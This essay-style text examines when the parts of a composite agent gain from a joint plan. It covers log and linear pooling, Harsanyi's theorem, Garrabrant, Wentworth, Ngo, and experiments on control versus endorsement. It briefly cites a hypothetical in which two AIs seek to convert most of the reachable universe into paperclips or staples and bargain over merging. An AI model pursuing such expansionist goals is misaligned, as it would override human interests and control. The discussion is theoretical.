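Lee and colleagues define mathematically what it means for a part to gain from belonging to a whole. They represent each agent by a probability distribution over outcomes and assume that an agent expects the outcomes it is trying to bring about. A hungry agent, for example, gives a high probability to eating. Agent *i*'s welfare from outcome *o* is log *Pᵢ*(*o*), the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because they wanted to study neural networks, and language models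 are trained to give a high log-probability to the text they have to predict.

They compare two ways of combining agents, whose weights βᵢ add up to 1:

Linear pool: *P*(*o*) = Σ βᵢ*Pᵢ*(*o*)

Logarithmic pool: *P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × Π *Pᵢ*(*o*)^βᵢ

Σ is a sum over the agents, Π is a product over them, and *Z* is the number that makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. The linear pool amounts to random dictatorship, in which one member is picked with probability equal to its weight and acts as it would alone. In the pollution simulation, a country behaved least like a single agent under this rule. The logarithmic pool averages the members' log scores, which are their utilities in this model. It also gives every member a veto, because if any member gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too.

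An agent's welfare gap is its expected log score under the pool minus its expected log score under its own distribution:

Δᵢ = Σ *P*(*o*) log *Pᵢ*(*o*) − Σ *Pᵢ*(*o*) log *Pᵢ*(*o*)

Here the sums run over the outcomes. The agent gains from joining if Δᵢ is positive.

Suppose a firm's sales and engineering divisions have equal weights, and the possible outcomes are expanding into Canada, expanding into Brazil and staying in its home market.

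| | Canada | Brazil | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Engineering | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On its own, the sales division expects a score of 0.90 × ln 0.90 + 0.07 × ln 0.07 + 0.03 × ln 0.03, or about −0.386. We find its expected score under a pool by keeping the logarithms and replacing the probabilities in front of them with the pool's. By symmetry, engineering has the same scores.

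Now suppose the divisions disagree much more. Sales has the distribution (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) and engineering has (0.45, 0.05, 0.50). The logarithmic pool is then about (0.587, 0.206, 0.206), so the firm will probably choose Canada, which both divisions like almost as much as their favourite.

| Each division's expected log score | Alone | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strongly favour Canada | −0.386 | −0.381 | −0.403 |
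| Canada is a compromise | −0.856 | −1.230 | −1.374 |

Both divisions gain slightly from the logarithmic pool when they already agree on Canada, and both lose heavily when they don't. Lee and colleagues prove an identity that explains why:

Δᵢ = *H*(*Pᵢ*) − *H*(*P*) − *KL*(*P* ‖ *Pᵢ*)

*H* is entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pool is from the agent's distribution. An agent gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than the agent's by more than this divergence. When both divisions favour Canada, the sum is 0.386 − 0.372 − 0.008, or about 0.006. When Canada is a compromise, it is 0.856 − 0.964 − 0.266, or about −0.374.

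### When unanimous gains are possible

With only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't both gain. If agent *i* gives Canada a probability *xᵢ* and the pool gives it *x*, the agent's welfare gap is (*x* − *xᵢ*) × log(*xᵢ*/(1 − *xᵢ*)). An agent that leans towards Canada therefore gains only if the pool gives Canada a higher probability than the agent does. The pool's probability always falls between those of its two members. If they give Canada 0.9 and 0.6, the pool gives it about 0.79, so the agent at 0.6 gains 0.08 and the agent at 0.9 loses 0.25. If the agents lean in opposite directions, both lose.

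Lee and colleagues prove that when there are three or more outcomes, every member of a group can gain under logarithmic pooling, whatever the group's size. In their construction, all the members are nearly certain of the same outcome, and each has a private alternative that the others consider almost impossible. Pooling nearly eliminates the private alternatives and makes the shared favourite even more likely.

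Under linear pooling, whenever one member strictly gains, another loses. A unanimous gain would require extra concentration, but averaging different distributions produces one that is more spread out than its members are on average.

Some agents are incompatible whatever their weights. Suppose three divisions each assign a probability of 0.98 to a different outcome and 0.01 to each of the other two. A division gains only if its favourite outcome gets more than 0.98 in the pool. At most one outcome can get that much, so at least two divisions lose.

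A part can also gain while one of its own parts loses. Suppose that in the firm where both divisions favour Canada, the sales division consists of two equally weighted teams with distributions (0.789, 0.184, 0.026) and (0.944, 0.024, 0.031). Their logarithmic pool is the sales division's distribution, so dividing it into teams changes nothing in the firm, and the division still gains 0.006 by belonging to it. But the team that is keener on Brazil rises from −0.594 to −0.461, while the other falls from −0.254 to −0.384.

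Lee and colleagues prove that such a split exists for any group whose members all gain. So the firm's divisions can all endorse the plan even when some of the teams inside them don't. In *Hierarchical agency*, Kulveit calls for a formal theory that could describe how a whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. Lee and colleagues' result covers a related case, in which a part gains overall but something within it loses, though the result concerns welfare rather than agency.

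### Whether a gain in the model is endorsement

The firm that compromises on Canada is a hard case for the view that endorsing a plan is the same as gaining from it. Both divisions prefer the compromise to tossing a coin for control, since each scores −1.230 under the compromise (the logarithmic pool) and −1.374 under the coin toss (the linear pool). Many real committees would be pleased with the compromise. It counts as a loss because the baseline in the model is what each division would do in sole charge, an option that few members of real groups have.

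That standard does have one advantage, which is that an owner can't create a welfare gain by making unemployment worse. Doing so can make compliance more attractive, but the standard doesn't use unemployment as its point of comparison.

The model doesn't account for whether people accept the procedure. It counts an outvoted citizen as a loser, however fair she thinks the vote was. Her support for the result comes from accepting the procedure rather than from her probability of getting what she wants.

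The model gives higher scores for prior agreement on a favourite, especially with someone more extreme. Lee and colleagues use this fact in a proof. Suppose the sales division that gives Canada 0.90 pools with a zealot whose distribution is the division's own, raised to the third power and rescaled, so that the zealot gives Canada more than 0.999. The division's score rises from −0.386 to −0.124. That gain is over 40 times larger than the one it got from joining engineering, although the zealot adds only a stronger preference for the same option. The zealot's score falls by about 0.05.

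Suppose an owner trains his staff until each of them has a milder version of his own enthusiasm. Each then gains from being in a firm with him. If he trains them until they are exact copies of him, they neither gain nor lose. The welfare gap depends only on the members' current distributions, so it would be the same if the staff had come to agree with the owner on their own.

Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline, and say that its components needn't correspond to identifiable parts of a trained network. They don't present a welfare gain as a definition of endorsement. As a measure of endorsement, a welfare gain comes closest to the saleswoman's kind, which is wanting the outcome. Measuring the endorsement of the engineer who lost the argument about exports would require comparing the joint plan with whatever would have happened if the staff had failed to agree. Choosing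 that fallback is a problem for bargaining theory.

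## Whether a stable coalition must turn into a single maximiser

Parts that bargain well may not stay separate for long. If two divisions of a firm keep finding deals that benefit both, they could skip the negotiating by handing every decision to one agent that carries out the best deal each time. Several theorems suggest that this agent would maximise expected utility, with a utility function that is a weighted sum of the divisions' own. Ngo's coalition of cooperating parts would then be only a passing stage, because every efficient coalition would end up choosing like one person with mixed tastes.

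### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what a group's preferences must look like if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and its members' preferences do too. He linked the two with the Pareto principle. In its strong form, if every member thinks one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers it, so does the group. Harsanyi's theorem is that the group must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

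*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *wₙuₙ*

Under the strong Pareto principle, every member's utility gets a positive weight. Arrow's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it covers rules that use only how members rank the options, while Harsanyi's rule also uses their attitudes to risk.

Harsanyi meant the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove it by dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work for a firm. Suppose the sales division wants a showroom, the engineers want a laboratory, and neither cares about the other's project. The firm considers two plans that depend on a coin toss. Under the first, it builds both on heads and neither on tails. Under the second, it builds only the showroom on heads and only the laboratory on tails. Each division has an even chance of getting its project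 under either plan, so by the Pareto principle the firm must be indifferent between them.

If building neither has a utility of 0, the first toss is worth half the utility of building both. The second is worth half the sum of the utilities of building the showroom alone and the laboratory alone. The utility of building both must therefore equal that sum. Since only the sales division cares about the showroom, the firm's utility for it is that division's utility multiplied by a constant, the division's weight. If the divisions value their projects at 0.6 and 0.8 and each has a weight of 0.5, building both is worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 to the firm.

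The first toss treats the two divisions alike, whereas the second always leaves one with nothing. If the firm prefers the first toss for that reason, it overrules two divisions that are each indifferent between the tosses.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A firm that gives its owner a weight of 1 and each employee a weight of one-millionth meets all of Harsanyi's conditions, so the sum can come very close to a dictatorship. The theorem also holds approximately for groups that are slightly inefficient. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if a group's violations of the Pareto principle never exceed some small amount, its utility function differs from a weighted sum by at most half that amount.

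### The argument from efficiency

Harsanyi assumes that the group satisfies the axioms, which is close to assuming that it is a single maximiser. A reply to Ngo's work avoids this assumption. A plan is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other plan is better for one member without being worse for another. With two members, each plan is a point on a graph, with one member's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. If the members can also choose between plans at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. The efficient plans lie on its upper right edge, and a ruler can be laid through any of them with the whole shape on one side. The ruler's slope gives a weight for each member, and the efficient plan maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities. Critch and Russell (2017) prove this formally in *Servant of Many Masters*.

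The ruler's slope may differ for every set of options, so the members could still bargain afresh each time. But they can usually do better by agreeing on fixed weights in advance. In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob both value cake linearly, so half a cake is worth half as much to them as a whole one. Suppose they are equally likely to receive an ordinary cake, worth 1 to whoever eats it, or a special one, worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob.

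| Plan | Ordinary cake | Special cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split whichever cake arrives | Half each | Half each | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Maximise 2 × Alice's utility + Bob's | All to Alice | All to Bob | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The fixed weights leave Alice no worse off and give Bob 50% more. This is a good reason for a coalition to behave more like a single maximiser, but the arrangement works only if the members keep to the deal. When the ordinary cake arrives, Bob gets none of it, so he would gain by demanding to renegotiate.

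### When the members disagree about the facts

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Critch and Russell describe two people whose robot will divide a cake for them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. The first is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and the second is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives the whole cake to the first person when it is red and to the second when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

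A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because the cake's colour doesn't affect how it divides the cake. It gives everything to the first person only if his weight is at least two-thirds of the total, and everything to the second only if the first person's weight is at most one-third. In between, it splits the cake. To settle the bet, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability he gave to the colour it sees. If the weights were equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 and 0.1, and the first person gets the cake.

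Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent must keep shifting its weights in this way, towards whichever member has better predicted the agent's observations. They also show that such an agent is still a maximiser, but an unusual one whose values depend on its beliefs. It acts as if a coin toss had settled which member's picture of the world is true, and it serves each member in the worlds that member believes in.

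Groups that form their beliefs and values separately have a harder problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. If the group also adopts any belief all its members share and always chooses efficiently, its beliefs must be those of one member. Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995 for groups that follow Savage's axioms. To satisfy the weak Pareto principle, which covers only cases where everyone has a strict preference, a group whose members differ enough must take its beliefs or its values from one member. It cannot satisfy the strong principle.

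*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example of how this happens. The people of a poor country all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and ideas that their old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life and expect only a little extra trade. The figures below are invented, and going without a bridge is worth 0 to everyone.

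| | Modernisers | Traditionalists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Value of a flood | 5 | −10 | −2.5 |
| Value of a little trade | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected value of the bridge | 4.5 | 0.8 | −0.75 |

A government that averaged its citizens' beliefs and values would reject a bridge that every citizen wants. Mongin thinks the Pareto principle shouldn't apply in such cases, because the citizens agree on the bridge for conflicting reasons. Their shared preference therefore gives the government no clear reason to build it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that a suitably restricted version of the principle allows a group to average its members' utilities and, separately, their beliefs.

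But people can also agree on a probability because each of them lacks what the other knows. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem for the restricted principle, and Mongin gives an example. Two people each draw a white ball from an urn that contains very few of them, and each sees only his own ball. Each assumes that the other probably drew a black one, so both think that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Anyone who hears both opinions can work out that the number is two.

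In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) requires a group to maximise expected utility and to revise its beliefs correctly as evidence comes in. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, the group must average its members' values but combine their beliefs by multiplication, as in logarithmic pooling. Members who disagree about the facts can therefore merge into an ordinary maximiser, but they must give up some deals that all of them would have accepted.

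### A fair coin and the independence axiom

Ngo's own objection to weighted sums applies even when everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose Alice and Bob have one cake that they can't cut. They can give it to Alice, give it to Bob, or toss a fair coin for it.

| | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Sum with weights of 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
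| Bob gets the cake | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| They toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the weights are unequal, the sum is highest when the person with the larger weight gets the cake. If they are equal, all three options tie. No weighted sum can make the coin toss strictly better than both other options, because a gamble's expected value is never higher than the value of its best outcome. The coin toss is efficient, so it does maximise a weighted sum, but only in a tie. If Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.501, maximising the sum gives her the cake for certain.

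Multiplying the expected utilities favours the coin. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise such a product, with each person's utility measured relative to what they would get without a deal. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, has built an account of rational choice on the same idea, which requires him to reject independence.

In the cake example, ranking options by the product puts the coin above giving Alice the cake. By independence, this preference should survive if we mix each option half and half with giving Bob the cake. Mixed this way, the coin becomes a lottery in which Bob gets the cake three times out of four, with a product of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Giving Alice the cake becomes the original coin, with a product of 0.25, so the preference reverses.

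Garrabrant's own example is a married couple choosing where to live. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston. He also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would love and which she likes about as much as Boston. These invented utilities fit the story:

| | Wife | Husband | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Boston | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| California if he gets the job, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.2 | 36.1 |
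| California if he gets the job, otherwise Boston | 4.0 | 8.6 | 34.4 |

They would pick Boston if the only choices were Boston and Atlanta. But if California is also a possibility, they plan to fall back on Atlanta, because he is already likely to get what he wants and it is her turn.

Garrabrant replies that a trader couldn't exploit them by waiting until the job falls through and then charging them a penny to switch to Boston, because they wouldn't pay. They agreed on Atlanta as part of a fair plan, and they stick to it even though California is no longer possible. Like the musician who refused a job because of one she had already turned down, they let their choice depend on an option they no longer have.

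Readers questioned whether the couple needs to break the axiom. One suggested that the husband pay his wife to move to Boston, which could leave both better off. Garrabrant said he was assuming that no payment could make up for such a large decision. Another reader pointed out that a single utility function fits the couple if "Atlanta after he missed out on the job" counts as a different outcome from "Atlanta". That is true, but redefining outcomes this way can make almost any pattern of choice consistent. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967, arguing that a society may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to favouring one person outright.

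### Whether the members would accept the gamble

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo that agents with linear utilities would accept the gamble. Alice and Bob each value an even chance of the whole cake exactly as much as half of it. They could therefore toss a coin and build a single maximiser of the winner's utility, and neither could complain that the deal was unfair before the toss.

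Wei Dai had described a case with higher stakes. One AI wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the universe it can reach into paperclips, another wants to do the same with staples, and anything less is worthless to them. If they merged into an agent that maximised the sum of their utilities, the merged agent would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. If the chances were 51 per cent for staples and 49 per cent for paperclips, the paperclip maximiser would get nothing, so it would refuse to merge. A reader proposed the same remedy as Greenblatt, which was to toss a coin that both AIs trust and build a maximiser for the winner.

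Ngo answered that such deals are vulnerable to misreporting, defection after the draw, and manipulation by outsiders. If the odds or weights depend on how much each member claims to want something, a member can gain by exaggerating. Once the coin has landed, the loser has no selfish reason to keep his promise. A third party who can tamper with the coin, or change a weight from 0.5 to 0.501, can redirect everything the coalition does. A plain coin toss for a cake gives members little to lie about, but it is still vulnerable to defection and tampering.

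For this reason Ngo turned to incentive-compatible procedures, in which each participant does best by reporting honestly and following the rules. His example is "I cut, you choose". Alice divides the cake and Bob takes the piece he prefers. If she cuts it into two pieces that she values equally, she is sure to get half the cake by her own valuation, and Bob is sure to get at least half by his. Neither has to trust what the other says, and there is no random draw whose result the loser could refuse to accept.

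The procedure can also be wasteful. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, and Alice likes only chocolate while Bob likes only vanilla. If Alice doesn't know Bob's tastes, her safe choice is to put half the chocolate in each piece. She then gets half of what she wants, although each of them could have had everything they wanted. And even this procedure doesn't always reward an honest cut. If Alice knows Bob's tastes, she can put all the chocolate in one piece and slightly more than half the vanilla in the other, and he will leave her the chocolate.

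The waste is hard to avoid in general. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object, then under broad conditions no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more. Harsanyi's theorem and the argument from efficiency both assume that the coalition can choose an efficient plan. Members who can't check what the others want, or hold them to their promises, may have to accept an inefficient one, and then neither argument shows that they must merge.

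### Committees whose members have vetoes

Some coalitions never agree on weights. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth considers a committee that chooses a pizza and changes its order only if every member agrees. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They will add either topping to a plain pizza, or add the second topping to a pizza that has one, but they will never swap one topping for the other. The committee has no utility function, yet no trader can lead it through a cycle of swaps, because every swap it accepts leaves both members at least as well off.

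*Why Subagents?* generalises the example. If an agent chooses among finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles, a committee of utility maximisers with vetoes can represent those preferences. Wentworth's best real example is a financial market. Traders quickly remove any opportunity for a sure profit, but a market as a whole generally has no utility function. Its response to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past trades. The traders will never vote to redistribute that wealth, because the losers would veto it.

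In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extend Harsanyi's theorem to such groups by allowing both the members and the group to leave some options unranked. The group's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums instead of a single one.

Wentworth and Lorell later argued that an agent with preferential gaps has a reason to close them, and their argument applies to committees like these. Suppose a woman and a man share a mushroom pizza, and both would rather have pepperoni. They can get it only by swapping the mushroom pizza for an anchovy one and then the anchovy for pepperoni. She vetoes the first swap because she hates anchovies, and he would veto the second because he loves them. They will keep the mushroom pizza unless they agree beforehand to waive some of their vetoes.

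Thornley replied that the committee loses out only because its members vote on one swap at a time. If they voted on the two swaps together, both members would approve, and neither would have to waive a veto. Wentworth objected that the members may not know whether the second offer will come. Thornley answered that they can then vote on the first swap as a gamble, and that they may well disagree about it.

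He illustrated this with one person's choice of career, treated as a decision by a committee of two. The first member gives money a weight of 0.6 and love of the work a weight of 0.4, and the second does the reverse. An accounting job scores 10 for money and 0 for love, and a music job scores 0 for money and 10 for love. An improved accounting job scores 11 for money and still 0 for love. Suppose giving up the accounting job leads to the music job with 90% probability and to the improved accounting job with 10% probability. The first member values this gamble at 4.26 and the accounting job at 6, while the second values the gamble at 5.84 and the accounting job at 4. The first member will therefore veto the gamble, though neither member is making a mistake.

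Thornley accepts that an outsider who designs a short-sighted committee might improve it by completing its preferences, but only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the committee will face one of two equally likely situations. In one, choosing A means missing a better version of A, and in the other, choosing B means missing a better version of B. If the committee chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of missing out is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever *p* is. He also admits that his position has a weakness, because an agent that can't rank two options may have no reason to resist a change that makes it rank them. The gaps in its preferences could then disappear even if it gains nothing from the change.

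### Groups that give an outsider no sure profit

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, extend the money-pump and Dutch-book tests described earlier from a single agent to several agents who keep their own goals. They imagine an observer who bets with all the players of a game. When a player chooses one action over another, he shows that he prefers its payoffs, so he should accept a bet that gives him those payoffs in exchange for the other action's. The players' joint choice is *jointly coherent* if no set of these bets would make the observer money from that choice and never lose him money, whatever the players do.

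In one of their games, the first player chooses top or bottom and the second chooses left or right. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

The first player always gets 1 less from bottom than from top. The observer bets with him at double stakes, so she wins 2 if he plays bottom. The second player should play right only if he expects the first to play bottom. The observer bets with the second player at single stakes, so if he plays right, she wins 1 if the first player has played top and loses 1 if the first player has played bottom. Altogether she wins 1 at top right, 2 at bottom left and 1 at bottom right. She wins nothing at top left, which is the only jointly coherent choice.

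Nau and McCardle prove that a joint choice is jointly coherent exactly when it can occur in a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator picks a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player his own part, and no player can expect to gain by disobeying. In another of their games, if the players choose independently, there is only one outcome where neither can gain by changing just his own choice, and it pays them 7 each. With a mediator, they can let chance decide who gets 10 and who gets 5, for an average of 7.5 each.

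The players have to act as if they shared the same prior beliefs, but they never have to add up their utilities. Multiplying all of one player's utilities by ten leaves the same joint choices coherent. A group can therefore lack a utility function of its own and still be impossible to exploit. This seriously weakens the argument that a coalition must merge to avoid sure losses.

Joint coherence is also a low standard. Suppose two divisions would both gain if they shared their customer lists, but each does better by hiding its own, whatever the other does. Only hiding the lists is then jointly coherent, so the group has to do worse to pass the test. The coerced firm passes too. If its employees prefer obeying to losing their jobs, obedience is their best reply to the owner's threats, and an outsider can't profit from it.

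### Members that become components

Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the theory of AI, argued that the parts of a very effective coalition stop being agents in any useful sense. He was responding to Ngo's claim that intelligent agents are coalitions of subagents. Wyeth gave the example of the Portuguese man o' war, a colony whose members specialise in floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing and can't survive alone. They work together so well that casual observers mistake the colony for a single jellyfish. Wyeth expected strong pressure to perform to turn the members of any coalition into parts of a larger machine in the same way. He also thought that a coalition of bargaining equals would be unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and become a single maximiser.

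The man o' war is weaker evidence than it seems because its members are genetically identical and so had no conflicting interests to bargain over. Honeybee workers do have such conflicts, and after millions of years they still have working ovaries and eat each other's eggs. The colony is highly effective even though its workers haven't become gears in Wyeth's sense.

Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very far from efficient. Whether he is right depends on what compromises are available. When Alice and Bob value cake linearly, they lose nothing by choosing a leader at random, as Greenblatt pointed out. But the two people with the robot value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If a randomly chosen leader kept the cake, each person's expected value would be 15, whereas splitting it would give each of them 20. The more members value a moderate share of everything, the more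 they lose by letting one of them take over.

Ngo agreed that coalitions can collapse, as countries often fall into dictatorship. But he thinks they are stable in another way, because countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by countries that don't. One reader doubted this would last, because democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century. The reader expected dictatorships to catch up once AI can do most people's work, but neither the reader nor Ngo offered data.

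Ngo also had a reason for keeping subagents apart that was unrelated to fairness. The chess program Stockfish can ignore every rule of thumb because it calculates so many moves ahead. Most agents can't plan that well, so it helps them to have a part that can object to a clever plan because such plans usually fail, even if it can't find the flaw. An agent that merges its parts may lose what that part knew. Ngo granted that a coalition and an ideal maximiser would act alike if both could plan perfectly, but he expects even AI systems far more capable than humans to fall well short of that. He agreed with Wyeth that his theory needs much more mathematics, and suggested asking what structure subagents would settle on if they bargained over it.

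Wyeth later changed his mind about part of this. His standard for an ideal agent had been AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected reward. He came to doubt that the hypotheses considered by an agent inside the world it is studying can ever include the true one. He now regards Bayesian learning as one good way among several to combine the advice of many experts, some of whom may have opinions on only part of a problem. But he still isn't convinced that treating agents as coalitions is the right alternative.

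## The argument that endorsed plans are more robust

A coalition can work well without turning into a single maximiser, but it might still fall apart sooner than a firm whose owner threatens everyone. Ngo expects the opposite. His reasoning can take the form of an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Control sometimes lapses.
2. When it lapses, coerced parts follow their own goals instead of the plan.
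3. While it lasts, control uses up resources and hides information.
4. Parts that endorse the plan keep to it when nobody forces them to, or repair it when it stops working.
5. So if two agents are equally coherent and otherwise alike, the one whose parts endorse the plan is more robust, and for that reason preferable.

Each premise is true of some agents, but this does not establish the conclusion, because endorsement can lapse too. We also need to compare how often each kind of unity fails, how badly it fails, and what drawbacks it has while it lasts.

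### When the controller goes

Rulers die, run out of money and lose the loyalty of their police. In 2009 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Whether a bullet kills or narrowly misses is mostly luck, so the countries where an attempt succeeded should otherwise resemble those where one failed. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader made no such difference. So at least some autocracies depended on one person staying alive.

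Most dictatorships don't depend very much on the ruler staying alive. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. An ageing ruler's colleagues often have time to agree on a successor, and the officials who keep the population under control have their own reasons to continue. Citizens may also each wait for others to act against the regime first, as in Kuran's model.

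Parts that escape control don't always abandon the plan, either. If the owner of the coerced firm died, the staff might go on exporting pumps for a year because the orders kept coming in. Some of them may have liked the strategy all along. The premise is most plausible where complying badly harms the parts, as it does forced labourers, and least plausible where they have come to depend on the plan.

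### What control costs and hides

Enforcing a plan through fear means paying guards and informers, but the loss of accurate information can do more harm. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who feared punishment for missing their targets greatly exaggerated their harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was probably about 200 million. The state went on taking grain as if the reports were accurate, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

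Willing members lie too. A division that supports its firm's strategy may still exaggerate its needs to get a bigger budget, which is why coalitions want incentive-compatible procedures. But fear gives people an extra reason to lie, especially about bad news, which is what a controller most needs to hear.

Control may also reduce goodwill. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in a two-player game. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none, and every point the agent gave up became two points for the principal. Before the agent chose how much to give, the principal could either leave the decision open or impose a minimum. Agents said what they would give in each case.

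| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift if left free | Average gift if controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 5 or 10 therefore backfired, but a minimum of 20 didn't, because it gained the principal more from selfish agents than it lost from generous ones.

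Later results were weaker. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the games with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 students in all. Agents again held back when principals controlled them, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. FORRT's online catalogue of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

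When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues asked the same students how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces, the answers resembled those in the original study. The researchers then ran the game with another 228 people, who earned a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to resent control more readily when resentment doesn't reduce their pay. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which employees say supervision would ruin their work.

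It may also matter whether the controller has to obey the same rule. In another experiment, the players first made an informal agreement about how to behave. A minimum still reduced effort when it applied to only one player, but not when it applied to both.

### Rules that people chose for themselves

If endorsement helps a plan survive, people should follow a rule more faithfully when they have chosen it. Some field studies fit this prediction. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites evidence that Indian farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and that tax evasion is lower in Swiss cantons where citizens have more say. But villages that write their own rules may have had more cooperative farmers to begin with.

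They designed their experiment to remove this problem. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student played a prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group. The groups then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected while the other player cooperated, and played ten more rounds.

| What the two players do | Own points without the fine | Own points with the fine |
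|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate while the other defects | 10 | 10 |
| Defect while the other cooperates | 60 | 48 |
| Both defect | 40 | 40 |

Without the fine, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. With the fine, cooperating earns slightly more if the other player also cooperates. A player who cares only about points should cooperate only if the other is at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate.

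After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count it. If it ignored the vote, it imposed the fine or left it out at random. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, when the only difference was whether their group or the computer had chosen it. In the first round with the fine, the following shares cooperated:

| | The group's vote decided | The computer decided |
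|---|---|---|
| Students who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Students who voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Among supporters of the fine, the difference lasted through all ten rounds, ranging from 20 to 32 percentage points, though it wasn't statistically significant in every round. Opponents were at first no more willing to cooperate when their group had voted for the fine. Their cooperation rose for a few rounds in the middle, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated, and then the difference faded. So voting did little by itself to win over the people who lost the vote, although there were only 17 such students.

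*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) confirmed the result with a different method. Among groups that got the fine, cooperation was 22 points higher where the vote had imposed it. Part of that gap arose because supporters made up 75 per cent of the students in groups that voted for the fine, but 53 per cent of all students. Weighting supporters and opponents by their shares of all students reduced the gap to 13 points.

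They then looked for the same effect in a work task. At the University of York, 216 students added up sets of five two-digit numbers for 20 minutes, and could browse the internet instead. They earned either a fixed £8 or 25 pence for each correct answer. When the computer chose the scheme, students on the piece rate solved 41 problems on average, and those on the fixed fee solved 21. When groups of three voted for the piece rate, the properly weighted average was 44.6, or 3.5 more than under the imposed piece rate. That difference could easily be due to chance.

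The researchers suggest that a vote matters mainly when each person's best choice depends on what others do. A student adding up numbers alone doesn't need to trust anyone, but one who faces the fine needs to be nearly sure what the other player will do, and knowing that the group chose the fine may help. This is encouraging for composite agents, since most joint plans are more like the case with the fine.

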